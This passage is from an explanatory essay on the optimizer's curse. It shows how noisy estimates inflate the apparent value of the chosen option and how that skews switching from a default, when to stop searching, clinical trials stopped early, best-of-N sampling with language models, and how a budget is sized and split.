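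Suppose instead that the act is permanent, but the agent can wait and learn the true value before deciding. At an estimate of 2.5, the corrected value is 1.25, so acting immediately gains 0.25 on average. Waiting, then acting only if the true value is above 1, gains 0.42 on average, minus any loss from the delay. If that loss is 0.05, the agent should act immediately only when its estimate is above about 3.5. An agent that corrected its estimates perfectly but compared acting only with never acting would act whenever its estimate was above 2, often when it should have waited.

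## When does an uncertain option wrongly displace a well-understood default?

Many decisions involve a default, an option that stays in place if the agent chooses nothing new. The agent usually knows the default's value well from experience, while the alternatives may be little more than ideas.

Suppose the agent knows that a default is worth exactly 1. Each challenger is worth 0, and the agent's estimate of it has a noise of 1. A default of known value works like the value of abstaining, so the chance that at least one challenger looks better is the same as before: 16% with one challenger, 82% with ten and 99% with thirty. Every switch loses 1, but when a naive agent with ten challengers switches, its new choice looks 0.71 better than the default on average.

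A naive agent would do better here if it knew less about the default. If its estimate of the default also had a noise of 1, it would switch 68% of the time instead of 82%, because it would sometimes overestimate the default too. Measuring the challengers more carefully would help more. Averaging four independent measurements of each would halve the noise and cut the chance of a switch from 82% to 21%.

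### The claimed gain over the default

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler also discuss "value added", the estimated value of the recommended option minus the estimated value of the default the decision-maker would otherwise have kept. This is a natural way to show that an analysis was worth paying for, but subtracting the default doesn't remove the inflation in the recommended option's estimate. If the default's value is known, value added is inflated by the same amount as that estimate. If the default's estimate is noisy but unbiased, its errors average zero over many decisions, so this is still true on average.

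With the ten challengers, the estimated value added averages 0.59 and the true value added averages −0.82, counting zero whenever the agent keeps the default. The estimated average can never be negative because the agent switches only when a challenger looks better, so harmful switches don't show up in it as losses.

A value-added claim can also be much too high when switching was a good idea. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to improve the standing instructions of a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In each of eight cycles, the agents analysed recent conversations and proposed revisions. The company tested up to three of them against the current version on real users for about 48 hours. Among the revisions that passed its safety checks, it adopted the one with the largest measured gain in the share of users who returned the next day, if any had a gain.

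The company adopted a revision in seven of the eight cycles, although only two of the gains were convincing on their own. Compounding the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%, or about 3.7% per adoption. Zhu and colleagues shrank each gain by its own factor towards the average for all the revisions, which reduced the total to 13.2%, or about 1.8% per adoption. Next-day returns across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways, and they don't treat the rise as confirmation.

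So the raw figures overstated the value added by a factor of two, but adopting the apparent winners still seems to have helped. Unlike the ten challengers, these revisions weren't all worse than the default. Each cycle also measured the current version again, so a revision adopted because of a lucky score didn't keep that score in the next cycle.

### A separate correction for each option

Since the evidence is unequal, the agent has to correct each challenger's estimate with that challenger's own prior mean and shrinkage factor. If the default is worth D, the agent should switch to challenger i only when

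m_i + h_i²(V_i − m_i) > D

If the agent isn't sure of the default's value, it should correct that estimate in the same way. The ten challengers all have the same true value, so their factor is 0 and the agent never switches.

The blogger titotal simulated a less extreme case in *The best cause will disappoint you*. A charity evaluator looks at thirty programs whose true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 100. The evaluator's estimates have a noise of 50 for the fifteen "grounded" programs and 200 for the fifteen "speculative" ones, which are equally good on average.

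Across ten thousand runs, the program with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time. titotal found that about 70% of the time, the program with the highest estimate was not actually better than the top-ranked program of the other type. Always funding the top grounded program saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the one with the highest estimate.

The shrinkage factors are 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8 for grounded programs and 100²/(100² + 200²) = 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative program needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, the evaluator chose a grounded program 90% of the time and made the better choice of the two about 75% of the time. The formulas for normal distributions give these averages for the same set-up:

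| Rule | Value the evaluator expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Top speculative program | 388 | 78 |
| Highest raw estimate | 392 | 90 |
| Top grounded program | 194 | 155 |
| Highest corrected estimate | 157 | 157 |

The full correction is barely better than the crude rule of ignoring speculative programs. Nearly all the benefit comes from no longer treating the two kinds of estimate as equally reliable.

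Now suppose the evaluator chooses between the fifteen speculative programs and a default, a well-understood program that saves 100 lives. At least one speculative program has an estimate above 100 in 99.7% of cases, so a naive evaluator nearly always switches, and on average it saves 22 fewer lives than the default would. The correct rule is to switch only when the top estimate is above 500. An evaluator that followed it would switch 17% of the time and save about 3 more lives per decision than the default. If the default saved no lives, the naive evaluator would be right to switch, and would save 78 lives on average.

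All of this requires the evaluator to know which programs are speculative. If it saw only the thirty estimates without the labels, it would correct an estimate of 200 to 85 and an estimate of 400 to 84. The higher estimate ends up no higher after correction because it very likely belongs to a speculative program. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which this effect is stronger, and exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit. The most successful people in the model tend to come from settings where early success breeds more success and luck can overwhelm ability.

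Evaluators sometimes make part of this correction under another name. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't explicitly adjust for the optimizer's curse, but it multiplies the estimated effect of deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. If the prior mean is zero, that factor is right when the noise is 2.6 times the spread of true effects. titotal points out that adding a second discount for the curse would penalise the same lucky result twice. GiveWell also argues that its close scrutiny of programs already reduces the problem. titotal isn't fully convinced, because equal scrutiny may still leave one program much more uncertain than another, and treating their estimates as equally valid would then favour the more uncertain one.

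### Choosing without a prior

An agent may know how noisy its estimates are but little about the population its options come from. In *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022) judge a rule for this situation by its worst-case regret, meaning its average regret under the true values least favourable to it. They prove that picking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule, even with only two options and unbiased estimates.

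An uncertain option can wrongly displace a well-understood default when the errors in its estimated value are lopsided. Suppose the default is worth 0, and the estimate of a challenger is 1.1 too high nine times out of ten. The tenth time, the estimate falls below that usual level by a widely varying amount, which brings the average error to zero. (For example, the chance of a shortfall greater than x could be 0.1/x, for x from 1 up to about 22,000.) A challenger worth −1 then usually has an estimate of 0.1, so an agent that trusts the estimate adopts it 90% of the time and loses 0.9 on average. An agent that first subtracted 1.1 from the estimate would never adopt a harmful challenger. It would sometimes reject a good one, but would lose at most 0.1 on average as a result.

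Mahdian and colleagues show that a fix of this kind works in general. If the agent subtracts from each estimate an offset that depends only on that option's noise, then picks the option with the highest result, its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible. The naive rule of picking the highest estimate also has such a guarantee if every option's errors are symmetric, even when some options are much noisier than others.

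That result is compatible with titotal's simulation, where the errors were symmetric and the naive rule did badly. The simulation averages over a known population in which hardly any program saves more than 300 lives, whereas the worst case includes worlds where one speculative program saves thousands and a sceptical evaluator would miss that program. The guarantee is also very loose, since the constants in the proofs are 24 for two options and 57,000 in general. An agent with even a rough idea of the population should probably use that information.

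Ben-Haim proposes replacing the prior with a requirement. The agent sets the least value it can accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its uncertainty and still meet that requirement. This multiple, the option's robustness, is (V − q)/e, where V is the estimate, q is the requirement and e is the uncertainty. Suppose a default has an estimate of 100 and an uncertainty of 5, and a challenger has an estimate of 130 and an uncertainty of 40. If the agent needs at least 90, the default's robustness is 2 and the challenger's is 1, so it should keep the default. If it needs at least 97, the default's robustness is 0.6 and the challenger's is about 0.8, so it should switch.

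This makes sense for an agent that must reach a certain level and gets little from exceeding it. It is less useful for an agent that wants the highest value on average, because the answer depends on a required level that such an agent doesn't have.

### Is novelty itself a reason for distrust?

An agent need not be wary of an option just because it is new. As titotal stresses, the shrinkage factor depends on the noise relative to the spread of true values. If one class of options is twice as uncertain as another, and its true values are also twice as spread out, both classes should get the same factor.

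If the speculative programs had a true spread of 400 instead of 100, with the noise still 200, their factor would be 0.8, the same as for the grounded programs. The top speculative program would save 621 lives on average, against 155 for the top grounded one, so an evaluator who funded only well-evidenced programs would give up three quarters of the available benefit.

An agent can't easily tell which of these situations it is in, because it sees only estimates, and their scatter mixes real differences with errors. In the original simulation, the speculative estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or 224. A noise of 173 and a true spread of 142 would produce the same scatter, but the factor would then be 0.4, and the top speculative program would be as good on average as the top grounded one. So an evaluator that overestimated the noise by about 15% could wrongly conclude that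 speculative programs weren't worth considering. With only fifteen estimates, even the scatter is uncertain by about 20%.

The average quality of new options also matters. Berman and colleagues describe a "champion-challenger" experiment, in which a company tests new versions of something against a default it has already optimised. They expect most challengers to make no difference. That is a good reason to set a low prior mean for the improvement, but it depends on the default having been optimised, not on the challengers being new. The same pessimism would be unjustified if the company had never tried to improve its default. Strong evidence about an option doesn't make it good either. As titotal points out, you can be extremely certain that buying yourself an Xbox will save no lives.

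Corrections for the curse can also protect a default too much. Berman and colleagues warn that common methods for removing the bias make the estimate more variable. A company that wants to be confident of an improvement before it switches may then fail to recognize a good challenger. Overly wide confidence intervals can have the same effect. Shrinkage towards a known prior avoids this problem because it makes the estimates less variable. But shrinkage already penalizes uncertainty, so a company that also demands near-certainty before switching penalizes it twice. Unless bad switches are especially harmful, the company will keep some defaults that it should replace.

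### Trying an option to learn about it

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses only once. If it will face the same choice again, it may be worth trying an uncertain option that is probably worse than the default.

Suppose the default saves 100 lives a year, and a speculative program from the original simulation is estimated to save 400. The program's corrected estimate is 80, so an evaluator choosing for one year should keep the default. But the program's true value still has a standard deviation of 89 around that figure. A one-year trial that revealed the true value would let the evaluator keep the program if it was better than the default and otherwise switch back. On average, this approach would save 20 fewer lives than the default in the first year and 27 more in each later year, for a net gain of about 220 lives over ten years.

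A grounded program with an estimate of 100 also has a corrected value of 80, but its true value has a standard deviation of only 45. Trying it also means 20 fewer lives saved, and the gain afterwards is about 10 lives a year. The two programs are equally good for a single year, but the speculative one is the better one to try. The uncertainty that makes its high estimate hard to believe also makes it more likely to be much better than the default.

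This advantage shrinks if the trial is a poor measurement. If a year's trial of the speculative program gave only another estimate with a noise of 200, the gain would be about 7 lives a year, and the evaluator would need about three more years to make up the loss from the trial.

The evaluator may be able to learn about programs without adopting them. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) defines the value of better measurement as how much the average true value of the selected options rises when the noise falls and the options stay the same. In titotal's set-up, cutting the noise in the speculative estimates from 200 to 50 would raise the average value of the chosen program from 157 lives to 183, so the evaluator should pay for better studies if they cost less per decision than saving 26 lives would.

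An agent that distrusts everything new has a harder time discovering and correcting its mistakes. An agent that wrongly adopts a new option can find out by using it, and can switch back if the choice is reversible. But one that wrongly keeps its default may never find out, because it doesn't see how the options it rejected would have performed.

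## Does overestimation make an agent stop searching too early or too late?

Examining each new option takes money, time or computing power, so a searching agent has to decide after each look whether to take the best option so far or keep searching. Overestimation can distort this decision in either direction. An agent has a reason to stop if the best option so far looks better than it is, but it also has a reason to continue if it expects the next option to look just as impressive.

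### The reservation value

The standard solution comes from Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. A searcher called Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each containing a reward X of unknown size. Opening a box costs c. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward. If opening a box takes no time, its *reservation value* z is the solution of

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

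The left side is the average amount by which the box would improve on a reward of z that Pandora already has, counting zero if the box contains something worse. If she has z, her average gain from opening the box equals what she pays to open it. She should open it if she has less than z and leave it closed if she has more.

Weitzman proved that Pandora does best by opening boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stopping once her best reward exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box. If there are unlimited identical boxes, their reservation value z is also the average value of the whole search after costs.

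Rewards below z don't affect the formula, so it can be better to open a risky box before a safe one that is better on average. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After allowing for interest, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. But the department should develop omega first, because it can still turn to alpha if omega fails.

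Pandora sees exactly what is in each box, but a real searcher often gets only a noisy estimate. If the searcher can't measure an option twice, Weitzman's rule still works as long as the searcher replaces the reward with the corrected estimate. A naive agent uses the raw estimate instead. Noise spreads the raw estimates out, which makes high rewards seem more common than they are and raises the reservation value.

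Suppose two suppliers offer options of the same quality, with true values that average 0 and have a spread of 1, and each look costs 0.05. The noise is 0.5 at the first supplier and 2 at the second. The correct reservation values are 1.07 for the first and 0.38 for the second, so the agent should start with the first, whose options are easier to judge. A naive agent calculates 1.46 and 3.61, so it starts with the second.

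### A search with noisy estimates

Suppose an agent can draw any number of candidates from a single source, and each look reduces its payoff by 0.05. True values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The shrinkage factor is therefore 0.5, and corrected estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71. The reservation value for corrected estimates is 0.77, which corresponds to a raw estimate of 1.53.

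A naive agent sees raw estimates with a standard deviation of 1.41 and waits for one above 2.00. A third agent knows how true values vary, perhaps from records of how earlier candidates turned out, and correctly calculates that their reservation value is 1.26. It then mistakenly accepts the first candidate with a raw estimate above 1.26.

| Basis for the bar | Lowest estimate accepted | Average number of candidates | Average estimate of the accepted candidate | Its average true value | True value minus search costs |
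|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimates | 1.53 | 7.2 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| Raw estimates | 2.00 | 12.8 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| True values | 1.26 | 5.3 | 2.03 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The naive agent searches too long. It ends up with a better candidate than the agent with the right bar, but the cost of the extra looks exceeds the improvement. It also expects the search to be worth 2.00 after costs, nearly three times what it gets.

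The naive agent overestimates both the candidate it already has and the ones it hopes to find, but these errors don't cancel. Correction shrinks the difference between any two estimates to h² times its size, while the cost of a look, c, stays the same. The agent should therefore continue only if the average improvement in the raw estimate is more than c/h², but a naive agent continues if it is more than c. It behaves exactly like a well-calibrated agent whose cost per look is h² × c, which is half the actual cost in this example. As long as the candidates share one prior and one noise level, with normal distributions, a naive agent always searches too long.

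The third agent stops too early because it compares an inflated estimate with realistic expectations about the next candidate. But if a look costs more than about 0.14, even the third agent searches too long, because it also assumes that one look reveals a candidate's true value.

Stopping too early does less damage here. The agent loses 0.05 if its bar is 0.47 too low and 0.08 if it is 0.47 too high. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2026), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, found the same asymmetry in a model without measurement noise, where a searcher with limited time tries one strategy after another until a reward satisfies it. They also simulated groups of searchers who judged what was available by looking only at themselves and at others who were doing better, which substantially lowered their expected rewards. An agent makes a similar mistake when it bases its expectations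 on the estimated values of previously chosen options.

The most harmful error may be to start searching at all. Suppose each look subtracts 0.30 from the agent's total instead of 0.05, and the agent can get 0 by doing nothing. The correct reservation value is then −0.04, so the agent shouldn't look at anything. A naive agent searches because it expects a net gain of 0.64. On average, it looks at about three candidates, which subtracts 0.92, and takes one worth 0.78, for a net loss of 0.14.

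### Measuring the same options again

An agent with a fixed set of options must instead decide whether to measure them again. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who studied how a program should decide what to compute, argued that a computation is valuable only if it can change what the agent does. A second measurement that doesn't change the agent's choice is wasted, even if it greatly improves the estimate.

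An agent can stop searching too early when its best option's estimate is high by luck, because it thinks that nothing will change its choice. In the earlier population of projects (average 10, spread 3, noise 4), suppose the best project has an estimate of 24 and the alternative is the bond that pays 15. An agent that knows the noise but ignores the population sees a lead of 9. Only a second estimate below 6 would reverse that lead, so the agent thinks measuring again is worth less than 0.001. But correcting for the population lowers the project's estimate to 15.04, almost the same as the bond. A second measurement would change the right choice nearly half the time and is worth 0.47.

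When both options come from the same population, the agent can make the opposite mistake. If two projects have estimates of 20 and 18, the same agent would pay up to 0.40 to measure the leader again, although the measurement is worth only 0.21. The agent is right that the ranking might change, but it overestimates how much the projects differ and therefore how much it could gain by switching.

An agent can also find the best option without identifying it as the best. Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana (2017), in *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms*, tested a program that searches for the best string of ten binary digits. The score was the number of ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The program flipped one digit at a time and kept the change if the new string scored at least as well. It was limited to 500 measurements.

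When the experimenters stopped the program as soon as it reached the best string, it succeeded in 97% of runs, and measuring each string once per comparison worked best. In a real search, however, nobody knows when the best string has been reached. When the program had to return whichever string it held at the end, its highest success rate was 65%, which required seven measurements of each string per comparison. Judging the program by whether it ever visited the best string would therefore make repeated measurement seem useless.

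### Clinical trials stopped early

Medical researchers often look at a trial's results before it ends. If the new treatment is far ahead, they may stop the trial so that other patients can have it sooner. A treatment is more likely to be far ahead when chance has inflated its results, especially early on. Montori, Devereaux and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, found 143 trials that had stopped early because the new treatment was far ahead. On average, these trials had recruited 63% of the planned patients, and half stopped after 66 or fewer patients had experienced the outcome under study, such as a heart attack.

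In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but were not stopped early for benefit. The relative risk, which is the risk of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as large in the early-stopped trials as in the others. So if the other trials found that a treatment reduced the risk by 20%, an early-stopped trial would typically report a reduction of about 43%. The differences were largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcomes. After allowing for the number of outcomes, they found no sign that having a formal stopping rule made a difference.

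Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) objected to the comparison in a letter to *JAMA*. They argued that sorting trials by whether they stopped early amounts to sorting them by their results, since trials with large effects are the ones that stop. The difference was therefore predictable even if the estimates had almost no bias across all trials. They agreed that implausibly large effects need shrinking, but thought averaging several trials would do this.

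Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the early-stopped trials still looked too good when they compared them with the average of all trials, including the early-stopped ones, though the ratio was 0.85 instead of 0.71. Because the early-stopped trials pull that average towards their own results, 0.85 probably understates the exaggeration, while 0.71 may overstate it. Both sides accept that an early-stopped trial usually exaggerates the benefit.

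Researchers who stop a clinical trial early can overestimate the treatment's benefit without having stopped too early. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials, using expert opinion about how often new drugs work and how well. In the trials that stopped early, the median observed reduction in risk was 55% and the median true reduction was 39%. But the treatment increased the risk in only 0.6% of them, so stopping early rarely gave the wrong answer about whether the treatment was better than nothing.

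It can still be the wrong decision if the treatment has side effects, is expensive or competes with another treatment. The benefit then has to exceed some threshold above zero, and an exaggerated estimate may exceed it when the true benefit doesn't. A shorter trial also gives side effects less time to appear. Catalog of Bias' *Early Stopping Bias* describes a 1999 trial of bisoprolol in patients with vascular disease who were having surgery. The trial was stopped early because the drug appeared beneficial, and guidelines then recommended it. Later studies linked it to a higher risk of disabling strokes.

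In another letter, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming argued that the exaggeration should matter little in deciding when to stop, because statisticians can correct the estimate afterwards. They thought it ethically troubling to keep assigning patients to a worse treatment just to measure more precisely how much worse it was. Their argument seems right when the treatment clearly saves lives and the correction is good. Guyatt and colleagues replied that trial reports usually emphasise the uncorrected figure.

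An early success might also discourage other researchers from running the trials that would correct it, which Guyatt and colleagues call a "freezing effect". *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published* (2016) found that 102 of 207 early-stopped trials were followed by at least one later trial on a similar question, with 262 later trials in all, so any freezing effect is far from complete. The other 105 had no published follow-up, but some of them might not have had one even without the early stop. The paper concludes that later researchers may have doubted the decision to stop.

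Trials can also stop early because the treatment looks hopeless, and these trials tend to underestimate its effect. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility* warns that the underestimate can be substantial.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

A Bayesian can reply that the stopping rule doesn't change the corrected estimate, as long as the prior is right. If the decision to stop depends only on the data, its probability given those data is the same whatever the true value is. The rule therefore multiplies the likelihood of every possible value by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

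In the earlier example with a naive bar of 1, the options that passed had an average estimate of 1.83 and an average true value of 0.92. Their corrected estimates are half the raw ones, so they also average 0.92. A researcher who stopped measuring a treatment because its first estimate passed such a bar therefore doesn't need to adjust the corrected estimate any further.

But a wrong prior can do more harm when the researcher chooses when to stop. Suppose many treatments have no effect at all, but the researcher's prior is a bell curve that makes no allowance for this. If the researcher can keep checking the results indefinitely, even a useless treatment will eventually appear to have a 97.5% chance of being better than nothing. In Liu and Garrison's simulation, the median overestimate rose from 15 percentage points to 24 when they assumed that fewer drugs worked.

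### How many answers should a language model generate?

*Best-of-N sampling*, a common way to use language models, resembles Pandora's search. The model generates N responses to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Usually N is fixed in advance, so the system may generate thirty more responses after it has an excellent one.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each response as a box. The distribution of scores for a prompt isn't known in advance, so their method estimates the reservation value as the scores come in. It stops once the best score is above an upper bound on that value. The bound starts high, which protects against stopping before there are enough scores to tell what a good one is. On two standard collections of prompts, the method needed 15–35%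 fewer generations than fixed-size sampling to reach the same reward.

That reward is the reward model's own score, so the result shows that the method finds high scores more efficiently, not that it finds better responses. If the scores are noisy measurements of quality, the method, like the naive agent, also uses a reservation value that is too high for the stated cost. Under the normal assumptions, dividing the cost by h² would fix this, but someone would first have to measure how noisy the reward model is.

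There is some evidence from accuracy as well. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, developed a method that generates at least three responses, updates its beliefs about the distribution of scores after each one, and continues only while the expected gain in the best score is greater than the cost of another response. They tested it on mathematics problems with a maximum of 32 responses:

| Language model | Accuracy with one response | Accuracy with 32 responses | Accuracy with BEACON | Average responses with BEACON |
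|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON cut the number of responses by half to five sixths and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy, so most of the benefit of sampling evidently came from the early responses.

BEACON generates more responses when the scores vary more, because a wide spread suggests that a better one is still to come. This is sensible if the responses differ in quality, but noise in the reward model also produces a wide spread. Wan and colleagues also protect the method from outliers by replacing unusually low scores with the average, but they leave unusually high ones alone. A system that picks the highest score is harmed more by mistakenly high scores than by mistakenly low ones.

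The time and computation needed for another response can also vary. Generating responses one at a time saves computation but keeps the user waiting. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) propose generating one batch and then deciding whether to generate a second. If the first batch was slow, the second probably will be too, so their method accepts a lower score. In simulations, it matched the reward of fixed-size sampling with less computation and waiting time combined.

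### When more samples favour wrong answers

In the cases so far, searching too long wasted money, but the accepted option still improved or stayed the same. With an imperfect reward model, however, drawing more samples can make the chosen answer worse.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds only if a correct response scores higher than every incorrect one. When there are few responses, it helps if correct ones score higher on average, but when there are many, the outcome depends on which group produces more extreme scores. If incorrect responses have lower scores on average but vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero as the number of responses grows.

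For normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect responses catch up at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct responses, and μ_w and σ_w are those of incorrect ones. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The scores of incorrect responses average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives n* = e², or about 7. Calculating the accuracy directly gives:

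| Number of responses | Chance that the highest-scoring one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |

With 100 responses, the user would be better off with one chosen at random than with the highest-scoring one. The agent would not see this from the scores, because the best score keeps rising.

Accuracy can also do the opposite, falling at first and later rising towards 100%, if correct responses score lower on average but their scores vary more. A user who stopped after a few disappointing samples would then stop too early. Even when accuracy eventually approaches 100%, it can do so slowly. With normally distributed scores, a reward model's failure rate falls roughly as a power of the number of responses, whereas a perfect selector's falls exponentially.

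Nobody knows which responses are correct at the time of sampling, so Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores, assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct responses, and estimate n* on that basis. Their rule stops sampling early if the curve with the lower mean is wider. The assumption about the means is the weak point, since a reward model that usually gives wrong answers higher scores would make the rule label the two groups the wrong way round.

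In the example, the agent could do better by changing which response it picks than by stopping early. A response with a score of 1.8 has a 69% chance of being correct, the highest of any score, and a response with a score above 3.5 is more likely to be wrong than right. An agent with this information could generate a hundred responses and pick the one with a score closest to 1.8, which would be correct almost 69% of the time. If it instead stopped after five responses and picked the one with the highest score, it would be correct 65% of the time.

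## How does overestimation distort the size and division of a budget?

An agent that picks a single option only needs its estimates to rank the best one first. An agent with a budget also has to decide how much to spend in total and how much to give each option, which it can't work out from a ranking alone. For example, two foundations can rank the same charities in the same order and still give them very different amounts.

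The amounts matter because money usually has diminishing returns. In a simple model, spending x on an option yields a√x, so spending four times as much yields only twice as much. Here a is the option's productivity, which the agent has to estimate.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An agent with a fixed budget should shift money between options until an extra unit would add the same amount to each. If spending x on an option returns a√x, an extra unit adds about a/(2√x). So a/√x must be the same for every option, which makes each option's share proportional to a². With two options, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 1, the first should get 80% of the money and the second 20%.

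An agent that overestimates every a by the same factor still divides its budget correctly, because the factor cancels, but errors are rarely that uniform. Suppose both options really have an a of 1, but the noisier estimate is 2 and the other is 1. The agent splits a budget of 100 into 80 and 20, which yields √80 + √20 = 13.4, about 5% less than the 14.1 from an equal split. The loss is small because the extra money still produces some return in the overfunded option. The opposite mistake, splitting the money equally when the true values are 2 and 1, also loses about 5%.

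Correcting the estimates can change how the budget is divided without changing how the projects rank. For example, the values in the earlier population of projects (average 10, spread 3, noise 4) can be treated as values of a. A naive agent with estimates of 20 and 5 then splits its budget 94 to 6. The corrected estimates are 13.6 and 8.2, which give a split of 73 to 27, and the naive split yields about 4% less than this on average. The shrinkage factor doesn't cancel here because it multiplies each estimate's distance from 10 rather than the estimate itself.

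When one estimate is noisier than the other, correcting for overestimation can change which project gets the larger share of the budget. For the two projects with estimates of 20 (noise 4) and 16 (noise 1), the naive split is 61 to 39 and the corrected split is 44 to 56.

### Deciding how much to spend

Suppose the budget isn't fixed, and each unit of money costs λ, perhaps because it could do that much good elsewhere. The agent should keep spending until an extra unit adds only λ, which happens at x = (a/2λ)². If a is 10 and λ is 1, it should spend 25, which yields 50, for a net benefit of 25.

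If the agent thinks a is 15, it spends 56, or 2.25 times too much. This yields 75 and leaves 19, so overestimating a by half loses a quarter of the net benefit. If it thinks a is 20, it spends 100, gets 100 back and gains nothing. In general, an agent whose estimate is k times the true value loses a share (k − 1)² of the net benefit it could have had:

| Estimate of a, relative to the truth | Spending, relative to the best amount | Net benefit, relative to the best possible | Net benefit the agent expects |
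|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 225% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 400% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | 900% |

Overestimating every option by the same factor doesn't change their ranking, but it can make an agent spend too much, because the cost of money isn't inflated along with the estimates. Even an agent with only one option can overspend enough to lose everything it might have gained.

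In the project population, a naive agent with an estimate of 20 spends 100 and expects a net benefit of 100, but gets 36 on average. An agent that uses the corrected estimate of 13.6 spends 46 and gets an average net benefit of 46. Using the corrected estimate is exactly right here, even though the true a remains uncertain, because the payoff is proportional to a, so its average depends only on the average a.

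Overestimation also does relatively little damage when returns follow a square root. If returns diminish more slowly, so that spending x yields a·x^0.8, the best amount to spend is proportional to the fifth power of a. An agent that overestimates a by half then spends 7.6 times the best amount, and its net loss is five times as large as the net gain it could have had. With a fixed budget, estimates of 2 and 1 would produce a 97/3 split, which would lose 10% of the achievable return if both values were really 1. So I expect the worst budgeting mistakes where an option can absorb a lot of money before the return on each extra dollar falls much.

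### Projects that get all their funding or none

A city can't usefully build a third of a bridge. Organisations with many all-or-nothing proposals like this have to find the combination that offers the most value within the budget, and here too, ranking the projects individually may not be enough to find it.

Suppose an organisation has $2 million. Project A would cost all of it and has an estimated value of 25. Projects B and C cost $1 million each and have estimates of 12 and 11. If all three values come from the usual population, a naive agent picks A, because 25 is more than the combined 23 for B and C. The corrected values are 15.4 for A and 21.1 for B and C together, so the agent should pick B and C. A is still the best single project after correction, but its lead over each of the others is much smaller.

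Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014), in *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, showed that Bayesian correction in problems of this kind increases the expected value of the chosen projects, increases the expected number that belong in the truly best portfolio, and removes the expected gap between estimated and actual value. Tran (2017) notes in the thesis *Bayesian-adjusted Estimates in Project Selection* that the expected value of the chosen projects increases only if the correction changes which projects the organisation selects.

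Vilkkumaa's 2014 talk *Lectio Praecursoria* gives the example of choosing two projects out of six that are all equally valuable. If the errors in the estimates are independent and normal, the two highest estimates together exceed the true total by an average of about 1.9 times the standard deviation of those errors. Any choice would have been equally good, but anyone who budgets on the estimated income will run short.

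Even a budget that looks cautious can overstate the value of the projects it funds. In *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, Kettunen and Salo (2017) consider an organisation that can carry out 10 of 40 proposed projects. The projects' true values average 10 with a spread of 2, and the noise in the estimates also has a spread of 2. The ten highest estimates add up to 125. After correction, the same ten projects still rank highest, but their total falls to about 112.5.

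A naive planner calculates that the portfolio has a 95% chance of being worth at least 115. In fact, it has a 95% chance of being worth at least 105, and about a 70% chance of being worth less than 115. An organisation that sets aside a reserve against bad outcomes, as the Washington State Department of Transportation does, would set aside too little if it planned this way.

A stricter limit on risk can make the misjudgment worse. Kettunen and Salo prove that, for similar projects, tightening the limit raises the estimated value in a bad outcome more than the correct value. This is due to the threshold effect, since portfolios with lucky estimates are more likely to meet the limit. But the error can also go the other way. For an organisation that funds two of three small projects, the naive estimate for a bad outcome is slightly too pessimistic on average, because correction also narrows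 the range of likely values.

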